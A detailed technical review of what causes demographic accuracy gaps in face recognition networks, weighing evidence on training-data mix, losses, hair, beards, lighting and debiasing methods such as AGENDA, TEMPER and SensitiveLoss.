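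CLIP also introduces errors. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of CLIP with the same design as SCOUT's but different training data. That version labelled 78% of female doctors and 39% of male doctors as nurses. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) notes that CLIP can also falsely associate backgrounds with labels. Neither study tested CLIP on the cropped faces that SCOUT uses, where its errors may differ.

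SCOUT uses CLIP to choose the examples, check the features and score the edits. If CLIP treated straight black hair as a sign of East Asian ancestry, a hair feature could pass all three steps. Using new descriptions in the last step protects against results that depend on particular wording, but CLIP still does the scoring. A more independent test would be to photograph the same people with different hairstyles and under different lighting, and check whether an ethnicity feature stays active.

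## Whether the differences come from training data, network design or the photographs

Any of the internal differences described so far could come from unequal training data, the network's design and training loss, or the test photographs. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

| Source of the difference | Should change it | Should leave it alone |
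|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training on a different mix of people | Matching the test photographs for hair or lighting |
| Design and loss | Another design or loss with the same training data | Training on a different mix of people |
| Test photographs | Matching the test photographs for hair or lighting | Retraining the network |

A difference can also have more than one source. For example, long hair in the test photographs will cause more errors if the training set contains few people with long hair.

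### Training on different racial mixes

In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Manideep Kolla and Aravinth Savadamuthu trained a ResNet-50 with the ArcFace loss on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface. Each group has 7,000 people and about 300,000 photographs. They trained a sixteenth network on MS1MV3, which has about 91,000 people and is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian. The table gives accuracy on RFW, with a separate threshold for each group.

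| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African only | 89.8% | 78.8% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Asian only | 71.3% | 89.2% | 81.2% | 79.7% |
| Caucasian only | 74.5% | 77.7% | 92.4% | 84.3% |
| Indian only | 73.9% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 88.4% |
| All four groups | 94.9% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| MS1MV3 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Each network trained on one group is most accurate on that group, so the training data can create an accuracy gap and reverse it, as happened when Tian and colleagues retrained VGG-Face.

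However, the four networks are not equally accurate on their own groups. The Caucasian network reaches 92.4% on Caucasian faces, and the Indian network reaches 88.4% on Indian faces. Both trained on faces from 7,000 people, so the number of people cannot explain the difference. Either some groups' test pairs are harder, or faces from 7,000 people in one group are better training data than faces from 7,000 in another.

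Groups also differ in how much they benefit from training on other groups. Leaving African faces out of training lowered accuracy on them by 11.8 percentage points compared with training on all four groups. The corresponding losses were 8.8 points for Asian faces, 4.9 for Caucasian faces and 3.4 for Indian faces. Huber and colleagues found nearly the same losses in their frequency study. The smaller training set explains little of this, because the groups that stayed in training lost at most 1.3 points.

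Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest that a network can partly learn one group's faces from those of a similar group. In their measurements of average distance, African faces were far from those of all other groups, while each of the other groups was close to at least one other. Training on equal numbers of people from each group therefore does not give each group equal amounts of useful training.

The same experiment shows that training data can also cause an internal difference. The CH index, which measures how distinctly groups cluster, was higher for groups that were missing from training. For African and Asian faces, it was 158 in the network trained on those two groups and 2,323 in the network trained on Caucasian and Indian faces. The index rose for all six possible pairs, by factors of about 2 to 50, even though each comparison used the same test photographs and the same number of training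 identities.

Kolla and Savadamuthu had expected the opposite, that networks would separate familiar groups more clearly. But the index also rises when each group's faces are packed more tightly, so the result fits Valentine's idea that unfamiliar faces form dense clusters.

Across the 16 networks, the index had a correlation of 0.92 with the standard deviation of accuracy between groups. Much of this correlation could arise because both tended to be higher in networks trained on fewer groups, and so on less data. Among networks with equally large training sets, the correlation was 0.90 for the four trained on three groups, 0.87 for the six trained on two and 0.78 for the four trained on one. These samples are small, and only the correlation for networks trained on two groups is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

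### Why equal numbers do not give equal accuracy

Measured by the ratio of error rates between groups, a network trained on all four groups of BUPT-Balancedface is considerably fairer than one trained on MS1MV3, which has a Caucasian majority, although it is less accurate for every group. Both networks have their highest error rate on Asian faces, but that rate is 1.9 times the Caucasian rate after balanced training and 3.7 times after training on MS1MV3. The standard deviation across groups is almost the same for both, at 1.13 percentage points for the balanced network and 1.16 for the other. MS1MV3 is much larger, and the network trained on it makes fewer errors on every group, which shrinks the differences in percentage points.

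A group's share of the training data is also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group's faces. Training on MS1MV3 gave higher accuracy on Indian faces, which made up 2.6% of the data, than on African faces, which made up 14.5%. Accuracy on Indian faces may have been higher because they are similar to Caucasian faces.

Kolla and Savadamuthu's results only partly support Gwilliam and colleagues' finding that training data skewed towards African faces reduces bias more than balanced data. Of the four networks trained on a single group, the one trained on African faces had the smallest standard deviation, but at 4.70 points it was still four times that of the network trained on balanced data. The balanced set also had four times as many people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of size.

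Leaving Caucasian faces out of the training data gave a standard deviation of 1.10 in accuracy across the four groups, slightly below that of balanced training. The spread narrowed because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell from 97.0% to 92.1%. Accuracy on the other three groups also fell slightly.

Experiments on gender lead to a similar conclusion. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks, using two photograph collections, three losses and seven subsets with different shares of men and women. The best results came from the MS1MV2 collection and a combined margin loss related to ArcFace. For networks trained with these, the table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) on MORPH, a collection of police-style portraits, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000. The five training sets in the table each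 had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million photographs.

| Women in training | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Even a network trained only on women fails to match 2.3% of pairs of photographs of the same Caucasian woman, while a network trained only on men fails to match 0.5% of such pairs for Caucasian men. The two networks were trained on the same number of people, so that number cannot explain the gap.

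Albiero and colleagues found that the gap between women and men was smallest on all four test sets when the training data was 75% women. (The paper's abstract gives the mix as 75% men, but its tables and conclusion support 75% women.) For Caucasian faces, going from 50% to 75% women narrowed the gap mainly by raising the men's FNMR from 0.8% to 1.4%, while the women's fell only from 2.6% to 2.4%.

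### Balancing continuous ethnicity scores

Counting people by category assumes that everyone in a category is equally useful for training. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, proposed replacing the categories with continuous scores. They added a four-way ethnicity classifier to a trained face recognition network and used its probabilities as scores. If pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives photograph i for the person's labelled group, the score of a person with M photographs is

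s = (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ

A group's score is the average over its members. The method finds the group with the lowest score, removes that group's lowest-scoring person, and repeats. A variant adds up the probabilities instead of averaging them, so it tends to keep people with many photographs.

To test whether the scores matter, Neto and colleagues removed half of one group from BUPT-Balancedface and retrained. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the highest-scoring half of the African group, 91.9% with a random half and 90.0% with the lowest-scoring half. The choice of half changed accuracy by 0.9 points for Indian faces, but made almost no difference for Asian or Caucasian faces. These results support the method's assumption for two of the four groups.

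The next table compares score-based removal with random removal. The last column divides the highest group error rate by the lowest.

| People kept | Removal | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | None | 93.4% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 1.99 |
| 24,500 | Random | 93.2% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 1.84 |
| 24,500 | Summed scores | 94.0% | 94.3% | 96.2% | 94.7% | 1.58 |
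| 14,000 | Random | 90.0% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 1.62 |
| 14,000 | Average scores | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 1.16 |

Removing half the people by average score gave the same overall accuracy as removing half at random, with a much smaller gap between groups. Part of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces, and all four groups did worse than with the full training set. Summed scores worked better. Removing 3,500 people by summed score reduced the gap without lowering average accuracy. But this method tends to keep people with many photographs, so it probably left more training photographs than random removal did.

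The results also don't show that the choice of people made the difference. Asian faces had the highest average score, so the method at first removed nobody from the Asian group, which left the groups unequal in size. A useful control would remove the same number of people from each group but choose them at random. As Neto and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure how easily a classifier recognises a dataset's category, and this may depend on the style of the photographs as well as the face.

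### Network design and loss

Changing the loss while keeping the training data fixed also changes the gap. In the gender experiment, Albiero and colleagues trained networks with three losses on the same half-female subset of MS1MV2. On Caucasian faces from MORPH, the FNMR was 11.3% for women and 5.5% for men with an ordinary classification loss, and 2.6% for women and 0.8% for men with the margin loss. The margin loss cut the difference from 5.8 to 1.8 percentage points but raised the ratio from 2.1 to 3.4, so whether it made the network fairer depends on which measure matters more.

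The loss can also affect which attributes cause errors. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) tested 47 attributes on 3.3 million photographs of about 9,000 people. They compared ArcFace with FaceNet and reported that the two networks had the same design and training data. FaceNet uses a triplet loss, which pulls two photographs of one person together and pushes a photograph of someone else away.

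At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, FaceNet missed 52.0% of same-person pairs for people with blond hair and 32.6% for everyone else. ArcFace missed 7.4% and 7.3%. At 1 in 10,000, ArcFace also did worse on blond people, missing 12.4% of their pairs and 10.2% of everyone else's. The photographs were cropped and aligned differently for the two networks, so the loss function may not fully explain the contrast between them.

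In architecture search, a program chooses how a network's layers are arranged. According to Neto and colleagues, *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues, 2023) hypothesised that demographic bias could originate in the architecture, and searched for the architecture and training settings that minimised it. If such a search narrows the gap between demographic groups while the training data stays the same, the data alone cannot determine the size of the gap.

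A successful search would not show which part of the design caused the improvement, because it changes the architecture and the training settings together. The search also picks the best of many candidates, and some will have a small gap on a given test set by chance. Retraining the chosen design several times and testing it on new photographs would show how much of its advantage was due to chance.

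### Hair, beards and visible face area

Early attempts to explain the gender gap by differences in the photographs failed. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) kept only photographs with neutral expressions, then only those where the head was level, and then only those where the forehead was uncovered. Recognition was still less accurate for women each time.

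*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* examined the whole face instead of only the forehead, using a program that labels each pixel as skin, hair, clothing and so on. Women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, and their faces were smaller, so their photographs contained fewer pixels of face. The researchers blacked out the area outside the usual outline of women's faces in every photograph. They then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face area overlapped most with hers.

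After this matching, women's FNMR on MORPH was about equal to men's or slightly lower, with no change to the network. On Asian-Celeb, a collection of web photographs, the gap narrowed but remained. Balancing make-up as well improved women's results further. But women's FMR stayed higher than men's on MORPH, and the researchers suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike than men's.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, a later study from the same laboratory, offers another explanation for these false matches. Beards make men look less like each other, and facial hair appears in 90% of MORPH's photographs of African American men and 70% of its photographs of Caucasian men. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) removed all photographs with facial hair or a bald head, then paired photographs of women with photographs of men in which hair covered nearly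 the same pixels.

The table shows the gap between women's and men's average ArcFace scores, in standard deviations. As a check, Bhatta and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. The "random" columns give the average and standard deviation of the gap in those subsets.

| Photographs | Different people: before → after | Random | Same person: before → after | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
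| African American, MORPH | 0.51 → 0.13 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.28 → 0.00 | 0.31 ± 0.15 |
| Caucasian, MORPH | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.25 |
| Caucasian, Notre Dame | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.24 |

Bhatta and colleagues conclude that hairstyle explains nearly all of the gender gap. The evidence is very strong for different-person pairs of African Americans, where the matched gap is about 20 standard deviations below the random average. It is much weaker for same-person pairs, because the matched sets contain few photographs of the same person. The gap appears to vanish for these pairs, but it is only 1.2 to 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. *Gendered Differences* has larger matched sets and so provides better evidence on false non-matches.

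The result also suggests that women's embeddings in *Gendered Differences* may be more crowded than men's partly because beards spread out the men's embeddings. Repeating that clustering experiment without men who have facial hair would show how much of the difference remains.

The tools that detect facial hair also have error rates that differ between demographic groups. When Bhatta and colleagues checked their method, it correctly identified 81 of 100 clean-shaven Caucasian men but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American men. It wrongly labelled the others as having facial hair, so the matched set left out many suitable photographs. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) notes that most earlier studies of facial hair used only yes-or-no labels, and that their findings conflict.

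*Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) measured the area a beard covers. Asian men were clean-shaven in more than 75% of their photographs and had a beard from one side of the face to the other in under 6%. Pairs of photographs with a larger difference in beard area had lower similarity scores. The effect was stronger when both photographs showed the same person, so growing or shaving a beard may cause missed matches more often than differences in beards prevent false ones. Beards cannot account for all of the racial difference, because scores still differed between racial groups when both photographs had the same beard area. The effect of beard area also varied between groups.

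### Skin tone, brightness and other attributes

Skin tone is a common explanation for the higher FMR of African American faces. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this explanation using only photographs of African American men, so that skin tone could vary while the racial label stayed the same. They compared pairs of different men that scored just above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the score distribution. If dark skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs, but it was not with either ArcFace or an older network. Few of the men had light skin, though, so the test cannot rule out an effect across the full range of skin tones.

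The same research showed how much the photograph affects apparent skin tone. An automatic method rated 150 photographs of one African American man, mostly at the light end of a six-step scale because many of the pictures were overexposed. After colour correction using the grey background as a reference, most ratings moved to the middle and darker steps.

Brightness may affect recognition even if skin tone does not. According to Kotwal and Marcel, a 2023 study found more false matches with underexposed or overexposed photographs, and lower similarity scores when the two photographs being compared differed greatly in brightness. A group that cameras often underexpose could therefore have more false matches even if the network had learned that group's faces well.

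Other properties of the photograph can matter more than gender. In the 47-attribute study, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, FaceNet missed 60.0% of same-person pairs when the forehead was covered and 31.1% when it was not. It missed 42.5% of pairs for women and 33.3% for men. However, the attributes overlap. For example, FaceNet also did worse on people without beards, a group that includes almost all the women.

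Terhörst and colleagues checked whether unequal group sizes could explain their results. For each attribute, they drew random groups as large as the real ones and calculated

validity = 1 − (error of the random group matching those with the attribute) / (error of the random group matching the rest)

The study treated a result as invalid if random groups of the same sizes as the demographic groups had error rates that differed by more than 10%. It therefore rejected the finding that ArcFace does worse on Asian faces, where its false non-match rate (FNMR) was 16.7%, compared with 6.8% for other faces. But the random group of the same size as the Asian group had a lower FNMR than the other random group, 6.0% against 7.2%. Group size therefore lowered the FNMR for Asian faces, and correcting for it would widen the gap.

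Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up 1.6% of the African group in RFW but 26% to 32% of the other three groups. Women are usually harder to recognise than men, so the nearly all-male African group may make networks look more accurate on African faces than they are.

### A photograph effect that looks like learned bias

Suppose a filter in a network's last layer responds to skin and outputs zero on hair and background. Its average activation is then its response to skin multiplied by the share of the image that shows skin. The table compares three invented cases with groups A and B. In the last column, the researcher has matched the photographs so that skin fills half of every image.

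| Case | Response to skin, A and B | Skin in the image, A and B | Average activation, A and B | Ratio | Ratio after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the photographs differ | 4.0 and 4.0 | 60% and 45% | 2.4 and 1.8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Only the response differs | 4.0 and 3.0 | 60% and 60% | 2.4 and 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both differ | 4.0 and 3.6 | 60% and 50% | 2.4 and 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

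InsideBias would give all three networks the same activation ratio of 0.75 and classify them as biased, although the first responds to both groups' skin in the same way. Matching the photographs across groups distinguishes these cases, but only if the researcher matches the right property. If the groups' photographs also differ in brightness, matching them only for visible skin could leave a difference that again looks like learned bias.

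Researchers can swap the training data without knowing which property to match. A difference that comes only from the photographs should stay the same in a network trained on the other group, while one that comes from the training data should reverse.

In their early InsideBias experiment, Serna and colleagues trained two plain convolutional networks to classify gender, one on East Asian faces and the other on African and Indian faces. African and Indian faces activated the last layer more than East Asian faces in both networks, by 13% in the first and 16% in the second. Changing the training group barely affected the difference, so most of it must come from something the two networks shared, such as the photographs, the design or the task.

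In the ResNet, African and Indian faces produced 9% less activation than East Asian faces after training on East Asian faces, and 23% more after training on African and Indian faces. Changing the training data had a much larger effect in this design than in the other. If both designs were tested on the same photographs, the photographs alone cannot explain why. Running photographs matched for brightness and visible face area through all four networks would show how much of each difference between groups comes from those two properties.

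## Whether changing the internal differences narrows the error gap

Changing the training data alters many things a network learns at once, so it can't show which internal difference matters for errors. A more targeted intervention changes one internal difference and leaves the rest of the system alone. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because an internal difference and the error gap can vary together through a common cause even if neither affects the other.

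Interventions can still mislead, because they often change several things at once and can narrow the gap by making recognition worse. Suppose that, as in the crowding example, different-person scores average 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Same-person scores average 0.65 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose we then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to every score and reset the shared threshold to keep the overall FMR at 1 in 1,000.

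| Scores | FMR of group B divided by FMR of group A | FNMR, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 | 0.03% |
| With noise | 4.1 | 8.9% |

The noise cuts the ratio by two-thirds without removing its cause, since group B's different-person scores are still 0.05 higher on average. Measuring both gaps at the same overall FMR doesn't reveal that the cause remains. A test of an intervention therefore needs a control that reduces accuracy by a similar amount but leaves the internal difference unchanged.

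### Altering the photograph

The simplest interventions change the photograph and leave the network unchanged. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, on two photographs of each of 302 people, taken with different cameras. A morphing program calculated the average difference in shape and colour between two groups, such as white men and Black men, and added it to one photograph of each person. The edited face differed from the new group's average in the same way as the original face differed from its own group's average. The systems then compared the edited photograph with the person's other photograph.

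The table shows how often each system declared a match at the manufacturer's recommended threshold. Hancock and colleagues identify the systems only by number.

| System | Men edited to look female | Women edited to look male | Men edited to look Black | Women edited to look Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 88.6% | 19.4% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
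| 4 | 98.8% | 91.7% | 31.1% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 31.8% | 18.3% |

Five of the six systems matched nearly all the faces whose apparent sex had changed, so they can't have relied heavily on sex to recognise a person. The exception, System 5, is a poor counterexample because it was strict in general and also missed between 20% and 65% of unedited same-person pairs in four standard tests.

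Changing apparent race prevented far more matches, but this doesn't show that the systems relied more on race. The race edit may have changed the picture more, and the experiment had no equally large edit unrelated to demographics for comparison. One system's classifier labelled 128 of the 132 edited women as Black, but it also labelled 105 of them as male, compared with 8 before the edit. Either the edit changed their apparent sex too, or the classifier makes many errors on Black women.

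A match shows only that the score stayed above the threshold. In the earlier example of a direction that separates two groups, moving a face from one group's average position to the other's would lower a same-person score by 0.02, say from 0.65 to 0.63, and the pair would still match. Yet that direction made false matches within a group about three times as common as false matches between groups. Group information can therefore be too weak to prevent a correct match but still affect which people are mistaken for each other. Hancock and colleagues say that their data don't address differences in accuracy between groups. The tests of SCOUT's edits to embeddings have the same limitation because they too used only same-person pairs.

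### Training against a gender predictor

If group information in the embedding contributes to unequal errors, removing it should narrow the gap. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020) tested this for gender in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*. They first compared two networks, ArcFace and Crystalface. A linear classifier predicted gender with 76.0% accuracy from ArcFace embeddings and 80.5% from Crystalface embeddings. ArcFace also had the smaller gender gap at three of four false match rates, but two networks are too few to establish a relationship.

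Their method, AGENDA, leaves the recognition network unchanged and adds a small adapter, a single layer that converts the 512 numbers of an embedding into 256. Training has four stages:

1. The adapter and an identity classifier learn to name the people in the training photographs.
2. One or more gender predictors learn to read gender from the adapter's output.
3. The predictors stay fixed while the adapter learns to keep identity readable and make gender unreadable.
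4. The adapter stays fixed while one predictor learns to read gender from the new output.

Stages 3 and 4 then alternate, and from time to time the predictors start again from random weights. In stage 3, training minimises

identity loss + λ · [−½ log p(male) − ½ log p(female)]

where p is the predictor's probability for each gender. The term in brackets is smallest, at 0.69, when the predictor gives each gender 50%. It rises to 1.20 when the predictor gives one of them 90%. With several predictors, the method uses the one with the highest penalty. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender.

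AGENDA reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 64.0% for ArcFace and 67.3% for Crystalface. The next table shows the share of same-person pairs accepted before and after AGENDA was applied.

| Network and FMR | Men | Women | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% → 81% | 74% → 79% | 8 points | 2 points |
| ArcFace, 1 in 100,000 | 92% → 90% | 90% → 89% | 2 points | 1 point |
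| Crystalface, 1 in 1,000,000 | 67% → 32% | 63% → 32% | 4 points | 0 points |
| Crystalface, 1 in 100,000 | 84% → 67% | 80% → 67% | 4 points | 0 points |

Crystalface's gap vanished because accuracy fell for both genders and fell further for men. Women's results improved in only one row, for ArcFace at the strictest setting, an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000. The test had about 2.1 million pairs of women's photographs, so the threshold for that row depends on about two false matches. At 1 in 100,000, or about 21 false matches, women's results got slightly worse.

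Dhar and colleagues drew a separate accuracy curve for each gender, which in effect gives each its own threshold, so their results don't show what happened to false matches at a shared threshold. Their adapter also changed more than the gender information. It halved the length of the embedding and was trained further to tell people apart. Training the same adapter with λ set to zero would separate these effects, but they tried values from 0.1 to 10. Both the gap and the share of accepted pairs generally fell as λ rose.

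*PASS* (2021), the successor to AGENDA, extends the method to any labelled attribute, or to several at once. It also works on stored embeddings, so it doesn't require retraining the recognition network. It uses several predictors of the attribute and retrains them one at a time, so that while one learns, the others still penalise the ways of encoding the attribute that they have already found. The paper reports that this schedule is important to the method.

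Researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland independently tested the public PASS code on an ArcFace network for *TEMPER*, published in April 2026, and got poor results. Even at the setting that hid gender best, a predictor identified it with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the original embeddings. The overall FNMR rose from 2.3% to 23.5%. The false match gap also widened, with women having 2.5 times as many false matches as men, up from 1.8 times.

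The same study casts doubt on AGENDA's readability figures. On unaltered embeddings, a linear classifier predicted gender with 65.1% accuracy, while a classifier with four hidden layers reached 95.8%. A drop from 76.0% to 64.0% on a linear classifier may therefore mean only that gender is now encoded in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The accuracy of the predictors used in training is also an unreliable measure. In one variant of TEMPER, those predictors reached at most 51.8%, but a new predictor trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%.

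### Removing gender or shortening the embedding

The TEMPER method also trains against a gender predictor, but it starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which embeddings vary most. An extra loss term keeps the similarity between two photographs of one person close to its original value. Unlike much work on hiding attributes, the study measured error gaps at a shared threshold. The table gives results on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of about 3,500 people, at an overall FMR of about 1 in 1,000.

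| Embedding | Gender prediction | Women's FMR divided by men's | Overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 numbers | 96.0% | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| PCA alone, 22 numbers | 58.4% | 1.04 | 18.4% |
| TEMPER, 62 numbers | 57.0% | 1.09 | 5.9% |

TEMPER nearly closed the false match gap, but so did PCA alone, which uses no gender labels. Shortening an embedding spreads out different-person scores, much like the noise in the opening example, so a fixed difference between two groups' averages matters less in the tail. For unrelated directions in k dimensions, cosine similarities have a standard deviation of about 1/√k, which is 0.04 for 512 dimensions, 0.13 for 62 and 0.21 for 22. The smaller gap may therefore come from compression as well as from the loss of gender information. PCA with 62 numbers would be a useful control, because gender is still 80.5% readable there. If the gap were just as small,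 hiding gender would have contributed little.

TEMPER also increased some errors. The FMR fell from 2.7 to 0.97 per 1,000 for pairs of women and from 1.5 to 0.89 for pairs of men, but the overall rate stayed at about 1 per 1,000, so false matches between men and women must have become more common. The FNMR rose from 3.2% to 7.8% for women and from 1.7% to 4.5% for men, which widened the gap between them from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

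The highest false match rate (FMR) among ethnic groups was 5.1 times the lowest before TEMPER and 1.6 times afterwards. The share of same-person pairs accepted fell from 97.6% to 95.0%. On RFW, women and men started with nearly equal FMRs, and removing gender information slightly widened the gap at an overall FMR of 1 in 100.

Completely removing gender information from an embedding would make recognition impossible, because anyone who can identify a person from the embedding can look up that person's gender. Another method in the study came close to this at one setting. Gender prediction was near chance, but same-person and different-person scores both averaged 0.995, and the system accepted fewer than 0.1% of same-person pairs.

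The cleanest intervention in the study is LEACE, which gives men and women the same average embedding while changing the embeddings as little as possible. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 48.0%, about chance, but women's FMR was still 1.8 times men's. At an overall FMR of 1 in 100, the FNMR was 1.5% both before and after. In the earlier example of two groups on either side of zero, an uneven shift in the groups' averages produced the whole false match gap. LEACE would have removed that gap, so such a shift can't be the main cause in this network. Other forms of gender information could still contribute to the gap, since the nonlinear classifier still reached 96.0% accuracy.

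### Sensitive Loss and its heat maps

A different approach keeps the group information and tries to separate people better within each group. Serna, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *SensitiveLoss*, froze three trained networks and added one layer after the embedding. They trained this layer on triplets, each with two photographs of one person (A and P) and one of somebody else (N), using the loss

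max(0, ‖A − P‖² − ‖A − N‖² + Δ)

The loss is zero once the other person is further from the first photograph than the second photograph of the same person is, by at least the margin Δ. Training uses only triplets in which the other person is further away, but by less than the margin. More of these triplets come from groups whose members the network separates poorly, so training automatically concentrates on those groups. Every batch also has equal numbers of people from each group.

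The table shows the equal error rate (EER) on DiveFace. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal, and each group has its own threshold.

| Group | VGG-Face | ResNet-50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 1.62% → 1.84% | 0.63% → 0.84% | 0.79% → 0.71% |
| Caucasian women | 1.76% → 1.98% | 0.73% → 0.90% | 0.85% → 0.67% |
| African and Indian men | 2.06% → 1.63% | 0.88% → 0.74% | 1.11% → 1.08% |
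| African and Indian women | 2.33% → 1.77% | 1.41% → 1.21% | 1.98% → 1.79% |
| Asian men | 2.53% → 1.38% | 0.99% → 0.58% | 1.34% → 1.24% |
| Asian women | 3.15% → 1.44% | 1.26% → 0.60% | 1.27% → 1.17% |

With VGG-Face and ResNet-50, the gap narrowed partly because error rates rose for Caucasian faces. With VGG-Face, they went from the lowest of any group to the highest. ArcFace improved a little for every group, but its gap hardly changed. On RFW, however, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 3.62% to 3.02% for Caucasian faces and from 5.96% to 3.83% for Asian faces, and the standard deviation between groups fell by 58%. Lower accuracy for Caucasian faces therefore can't explain all of the method's effect.

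Serna and colleagues also report that ResNet-50's average Grad-CAM heat map was strongest for Caucasian faces and weakest for Asian faces in the original network, but similar for all groups with the added layer. But the maps come from a filter in the third convolutional block, which the new training left unchanged, so the filter gives the same activations as before for every photograph. Grad-CAM multiplies these activations by a gradient, and only the gradient depends on the added layer. The more even maps and the smaller error gap are both effects of that layer, so the maps can't show that more even activations reduced the errors.

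The change in similarity scores is a better explanation. Same-person scores were already similar across groups, and the added layer brought different-person scores closer across groups too. This fits the idea that crowding causes the gap, though different-person scores also define false matches. Ethnic groups still formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the new embeddings. The gap can therefore narrow while the network still encodes ethnicity, which fits poorly with the view that a network must lose group information to become fairer.

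Much of the improvement may have come from new training data. The original ResNet-50 was trained on VGGFace2, where about three-quarters of the faces are Caucasian, and the added layer was trained on balanced data. In one comparison, Serna and colleagues trained the layer on BUPT-Balancedface and tested it on RFW. The triplet loss reduced the standard deviation between groups by 42% and an ordinary classification loss by 38%, so the choice of triplets made little difference. Training the layer on the same number of unbalanced photographs would show how much of the effect came from balance and how much from extra training.

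### Separating the most similar faces

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, published in August, kept the training data the same and changed the loss. They argue that balanced data mainly improve a group's average different-person score, while false matches come from the tail. ArcFace compares each photograph with people's reference directions, but a deployed system compares photographs with each other. Their method, DeSCon, therefore adds a contrastive loss that compares photographs directly:

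L(a) = −average over p of log [exp(s · cos(a, p)) / Σₓ exp(s · cos(a, x))]

Here a is one photograph, p is another photograph of the same person, and x runs over all the photographs in the comparison, including those of other people. The loss falls when the similarity between a and p rises relative to the other similarities. With s = 64, the value in the paper, a pair of photographs of different people gets about 25 times (e^3.2) as much weight as another such pair whose similarity is 0.05 lower. Training therefore acts mostly on the pairs of different people whose photographs are most similar in the network's representation.

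Linghu and colleagues tried three ways to choose the photographs of other people: all those in the batch, only those of people from the same ethnic group, and only the ten most similar from that group. They trained networks with 50 and 100 layers on BUPT-Balancedface and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the groups' FMRs were at a shared threshold. The coefficient is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if only one group has any false matches.

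| Test set and network | ArcFace alone | Everyone | Same group | Ten most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, 50 layers | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| RFW, 100 layers | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| BFW, 50 layers | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| BFW, 100 layers | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| VGGFace2, 50 layers | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| VGGFace2, 100 layers | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

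The third variant had a lower value than ArcFace alone in every row, without accepting fewer same-person pairs. But the RFW results depend on very few errors. RFW has about 3,000 different-person pairs per group, and the published values differ by multiples of 0.06, as they would if each network made only 11 false matches in total. If just one of those false matches had fallen in a different group, that could account for the improvement from 0.64 to 0.58. The VGGFace2 results are more reliable because that test compares all the photographs with each other, but the improvement there is small.

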